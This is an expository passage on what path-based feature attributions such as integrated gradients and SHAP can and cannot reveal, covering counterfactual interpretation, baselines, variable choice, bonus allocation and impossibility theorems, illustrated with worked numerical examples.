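
Suppose a user has chosen a path whose contributions satisfy every axiom the user cares about. In the import example, the quantity contributes 8.58 to the rise in spending along the straight line, and management wants to know what it can conclude from this figure about the manufacturing department.

Sun and Sundararajan interpret contributions counterfactually. Anyone who claims that smoking causes cancer presumes that an otherwise identical person who did not smoke would be less likely to get it. A path method makes a similar comparison at every step, measuring how much the function changes if only one variable moves slightly. That variable's contribution is the sum of these changes. The 8.58 is therefore the total cost of buying a little more at each point on the path, at the price and exchange rate reached by then.

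This reading is correct for every path method. It also lets an advertiser compare unlike changes, such as a higher cost per click and a budget that runs out more often. But people often read more into a contribution than this.

### Undoing a change

Reversing a variable's change does not necessarily change the function by the amount of that variable's contribution. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 1 to 2, so that their product rises from 1 to 4. Each variable contributes 1.5. If $x_1$ went back to 1, the product would fall by 2. If only $x_1$ had changed, the product would have risen by 1. The contribution given by the two-factor formula is the average of these two effects.

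The contributions from a complete method cannot all equal the effects of undoing each change, because those effects add up to 4 and the product rose by only 3. In the import example, undoing the change in quantity would save 18, undoing the price rise 82.5, and undoing the change in the exchange rate 30. The derivatives at the final values gave the same figures. They add up to 130.5, so they do not divide the 86, but they correctly measure what undoing each change alone would save.

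Even the sign of a contribution can be misleading. Suppose a shop's sales rise from 1 to 2 thousand units while its profit per unit falls from 2 to −1. Its total profit falls from 2 thousand to −2 thousand. Sales contribute +0.5 thousand, because the average profit per unit along the straight line is 0.5. Yet if sales had stayed at 1 thousand units, the shop would have made a loss of 1 thousand instead of 2 thousand.

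### Predicting the next change

Sun and Sundararajan note that their model explains past changes and is not set up to predict future ones. The quantity in the import example rose by one unit and contributed 8.58, but another unit would now cost 18. A contribution can also overstate the effect of a further change. The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so $x$ contributes 1, but raising $x$ further has no effect.

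They suggest that an advertiser who sees a large negative contribution from the budget might decide to raise the budget. The contribution is a useful hint, but the advertiser knows the spending formula and can calculate spending with the larger budget. Anyone who knows the function can also calculate the effect of undoing a past change, rather than infer it from a contribution.

### Causes outside the function

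The spending formula gives the effect of each input but not why the inputs changed. If the firm bought more because the price rise made it fear further rises, then the price rise caused some of the 8.58 that the method credits to the quantity. A causal path could move that credit to the price, but only if someone supplied the causal relations.

A model learned from data raises a further problem because its output only estimates something in the world. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) discuss a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may subtract the part that age explains.

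Suppose the model's risk score is blood pressure minus half the patient's age. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 120 and a 60-year-old with a pressure of 130 both score 100. From the first patient to the second, blood pressure contributes +10 and age contributes −10. Because the score is linear, these are the only contributions that satisfy additivity, completeness and the dummy axiom.

These contributions correctly describe the model, but a doctor who concluded from them that age protects against the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues call inputs such as age "suppressor variables" and report that integrated gradients, Shapley values and many other methods give them non-zero contributions. They also warn against using such results to choose treatments. If a disease causes a symptom, treating the symptom may lower the model's output without affecting the disease.

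*Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise separates contributions from causal effects, and says that contributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise. Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that a causal model of the system is the ground truth that explanations lack. The user of a spending formula still needs to know how the inputs affect one another, and the user of a learned model also needs to know how they affect the real outcome.

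### The choice of variables

Contributions also depend on how the user describes the change. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of an advertiser who pays for clicks on two kinds of ads, search ads and ads on other websites (content ads):

| | Search: cost per click | Search: clicks | Content: cost per click | Content: clicks | Overall cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
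| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

Spending rises by $299, from $101 to $400. The cost per click doubles for both kinds of ads, but the overall average falls because most clicks now come from the cheap content ads.

The advertiser can treat spending as total clicks times the average cost per click, or divide the change for each kind of ad separately and add the results. A third option is to use total clicks, the share of clicks from content ads, and the two costs per click. All three descriptions give the same spending, and all three functions are multilinear, so the axioms give a single answer for each:

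| Variables | Cost per click | Number of clicks | Share from content ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall averages | −2,397 | +2,696 | |
| Each kind of ad separately | +150.5 | +148.5 | |
| Total clicks, share and separate costs | +951 | +3,496 | −4,148 |

The sign axioms cannot resolve the conflict between the first two rows, because each row obeys the axiom for its own variables. Higher costs never reduce spending, so a cost that rises must not get a negative contribution. But the average cost fell, so its contribution must not be positive.

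Sun and Sundararajan prefer the second row, which they describe as aggregating the attributions instead of attributing with aggregates. It is the better choice for someone who wants to know whether higher prices increased the bill, since both prices went up. The third row also uses the separate prices, but it gives them a contribution more than six times as large. Its path passes through settings with more than 1,000 clicks on expensive search ads, although the advertiser had only 100 before and after the change. So even with more detailed variables, the intermediate settings have to make sense.

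### The choice of starting point

A contribution explains a difference from a particular starting point. Consider a photograph of a blackbird against a bright sky, and let $x_1$ be the brightness of the bird and $x_2$ that of the sky, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a network's score for "blackbird" is $(1 - x_1)x_2$. The photograph has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so its score is 1. The straight line gives:

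| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Bird | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gray (½, ½) | ¼ | ⅜ | ⅜ |

With a black baseline, the bird's pixels get none of the contribution because they do not change, which is the problem that Lundstrom and colleagues describe. With a white baseline, they get all of it. Neither result is a mistake, because brightening the sky in a black image produces the blackbird, and so does darkening the bird's pixels in a white image. A user who takes the first result to mean that the network ignores the bird has overlooked that the result depends on the baseline.

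Business users can usually take last quarter's figures as the starting point, but these may not be the right standard for judging someone's work. Suppose the firm had budgeted for a price of 12 and for the old quantity and exchange rate. Spending then exceeded the budget by 42, of which the quantity contributed 15, the exchange rate 27 and the price nothing. When the starting point is the previous quarter, the price contributed 62.33 of the total change of 86.

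### Bonuses and blame

When management uses contributions to set bonuses, it has to decide who is responsible for interactions. At the old price and exchange rate, the extra unit of material would have cost only 1. The other 7.58 of the quantity's contribution arises because the price and exchange rate also rose, and the manufacturing department could fairly object that it controlled neither.

But if management charges each department only for the separate effect of its own change, no department is responsible for the 39 that the changes produced together. Completeness requires the method to assign this amount anyway, but it does not establish that any department deserves to be charged for it.

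Contributions can also create bad incentives. If the bicycle workshop paid its frame buyer according to the straight-line method, the buyer would lose all credit by buying slightly more frames than there were wheels for. Shapley-Shubik avoids this drop but may charge different amounts per unit for interchangeable goods.

Friedman and Moulin's theorem on four cost-sharing requirements shows that no additive method satisfying the dummy axiom avoids all such drawbacks. People who disagree about a fair division must therefore decide which properties matter most in their case.

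### What contributions cannot reveal about a network

Users of neural networks often want to know how the output would change if one input changed slightly. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods cannot answer such questions in general.

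They use a weak form of linearity, which requires only that each variable in an additively separable function receive the same contribution as it would if its own term were the whole function. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, satisfies this condition. So does every path method, even one whose path depends on the function, because the choice of path doesn't affect the contributions for separable functions.

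The theorem has two main conditions. First, some starting values must lie outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave near the input in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and that consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

The idea of the proof needs only one variable. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1, and compare three functions:

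| Function | Near $x = 1$ | Contribution of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equals $x$ throughout | Rises | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls to 1 | Falls | 1 |
| Stays at 0.9 until $x = 0.9$, then equals $x$ | Rises | 0.1 |

The first two functions have the same contribution but respond in opposite ways to a small increase in $x$. The first and third are identical near the input but have different contributions. The contribution is $f(1) - f(0)$, and the function's behavior near 1 does not restrict $f(0)$.

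Bilodeau and colleagues show that any rule that uses the contribution to guess whether the function rises or falls near the input does no better than a coin toss in the worst case. The rule's lowest probability of being right about a rising function and its lowest probability of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. A positive contribution therefore does not guarantee that raising the input raises the output, and a contribution of zero does not guarantee that the input has no effect.

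In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not quite apply to a criterion that a trial either uses or drops, because it assumes inputs with more than a few possible values. But the conclusion is still unsafe, because a criterion may help in some combinations of criteria and harm in others, so its effects can average to zero.

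Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out inferring a network's behavior near the input from the contributions that integrated gradients assigns. Integrated gradients satisfies both of the axioms they consider, and its contributions correctly add up to the change from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but that better describes Friedman and Moulin's result.

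### How often the inference fails

The theorem concerns the worst case, so contributions might still be a good guide to most networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the signs of the contribution and the slope disagree more than a quarter of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the starting values is between ½ and 1.

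The result as printed holds only with a further condition on the starting values. For $ax^2 - x$ with equally likely starting values of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs of the contribution and the slope differ in about 31% of cases. If 0.8 is the only starting value, they differ in about 2%. In this example, a contribution is a better guide to the slope when the starting point is close to the input.

The researchers then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 examples from each data set, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and compared the results with the contributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

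One of their tests is unfair because it treats a larger positive contribution as a sign that raising the input will raise the output, regardless of which side of the baseline the input is on. If the input is below the baseline, a positive contribution suggests the opposite. With the average as the baseline, roughly half of the inputs are likely to be below it, so contributions could do no better than guessing on this test, even for a linear model. Using each input's minimum as the baseline avoids this problem. That generally improved the results for integrated gradients, but they were often still close to guessing.

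Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and a user wants to know whether raising one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Three more evaluations, suitably spaced, are enough to detect any such effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated evaluations of this kind, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together.

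### Later work on the limits of explanations

The gradient at the input correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, but how small depends on the function. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with one range for a whole class of functions. This is too strong because, however narrow the range, a function can be flat at the input and steep elsewhere within the range.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study this problem more generally. Given a prediction and its explanation, they ask which functions could have produced both. They call the explanation informative if this set of functions is less complex than the set of all functions that could have produced the prediction. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

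By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is a decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the function has small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP does if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current methods alone could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

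Their analysis uses the gradient at a single point, and many of the negative results extend to anything computed from that gradient. Integrated gradients uses gradients along a whole path, so those results do not automatically cover it, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does.

Exact computation does not remove these limits. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values for single predictions do not reliably detect locally important inputs, even when the values are exact and the inputs are independent. Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg (2025), in *Position*, compare explanations to statistics such as averages, which may be exact but still need an argument connecting them to the question someone wants to answer.

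A less demanding explanation scores groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions of single inputs cannot adequately represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups can. For a product of two inputs, a score for the pair would avoid dividing their interaction, but it would not help a manager who has to set separate bonuses for the two people responsible.

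Another difficulty arises when researchers train several models on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can cover every pair of them while being faithful to each model and stable across models. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, one network may learn to output $x_1$ and another $x_2$. The networks make identical predictions on that data, but all the credit goes to $x_1$ in the first and to $x_2$ in the second. Each division is correct for its own function, so neither can show which input matters in the world.
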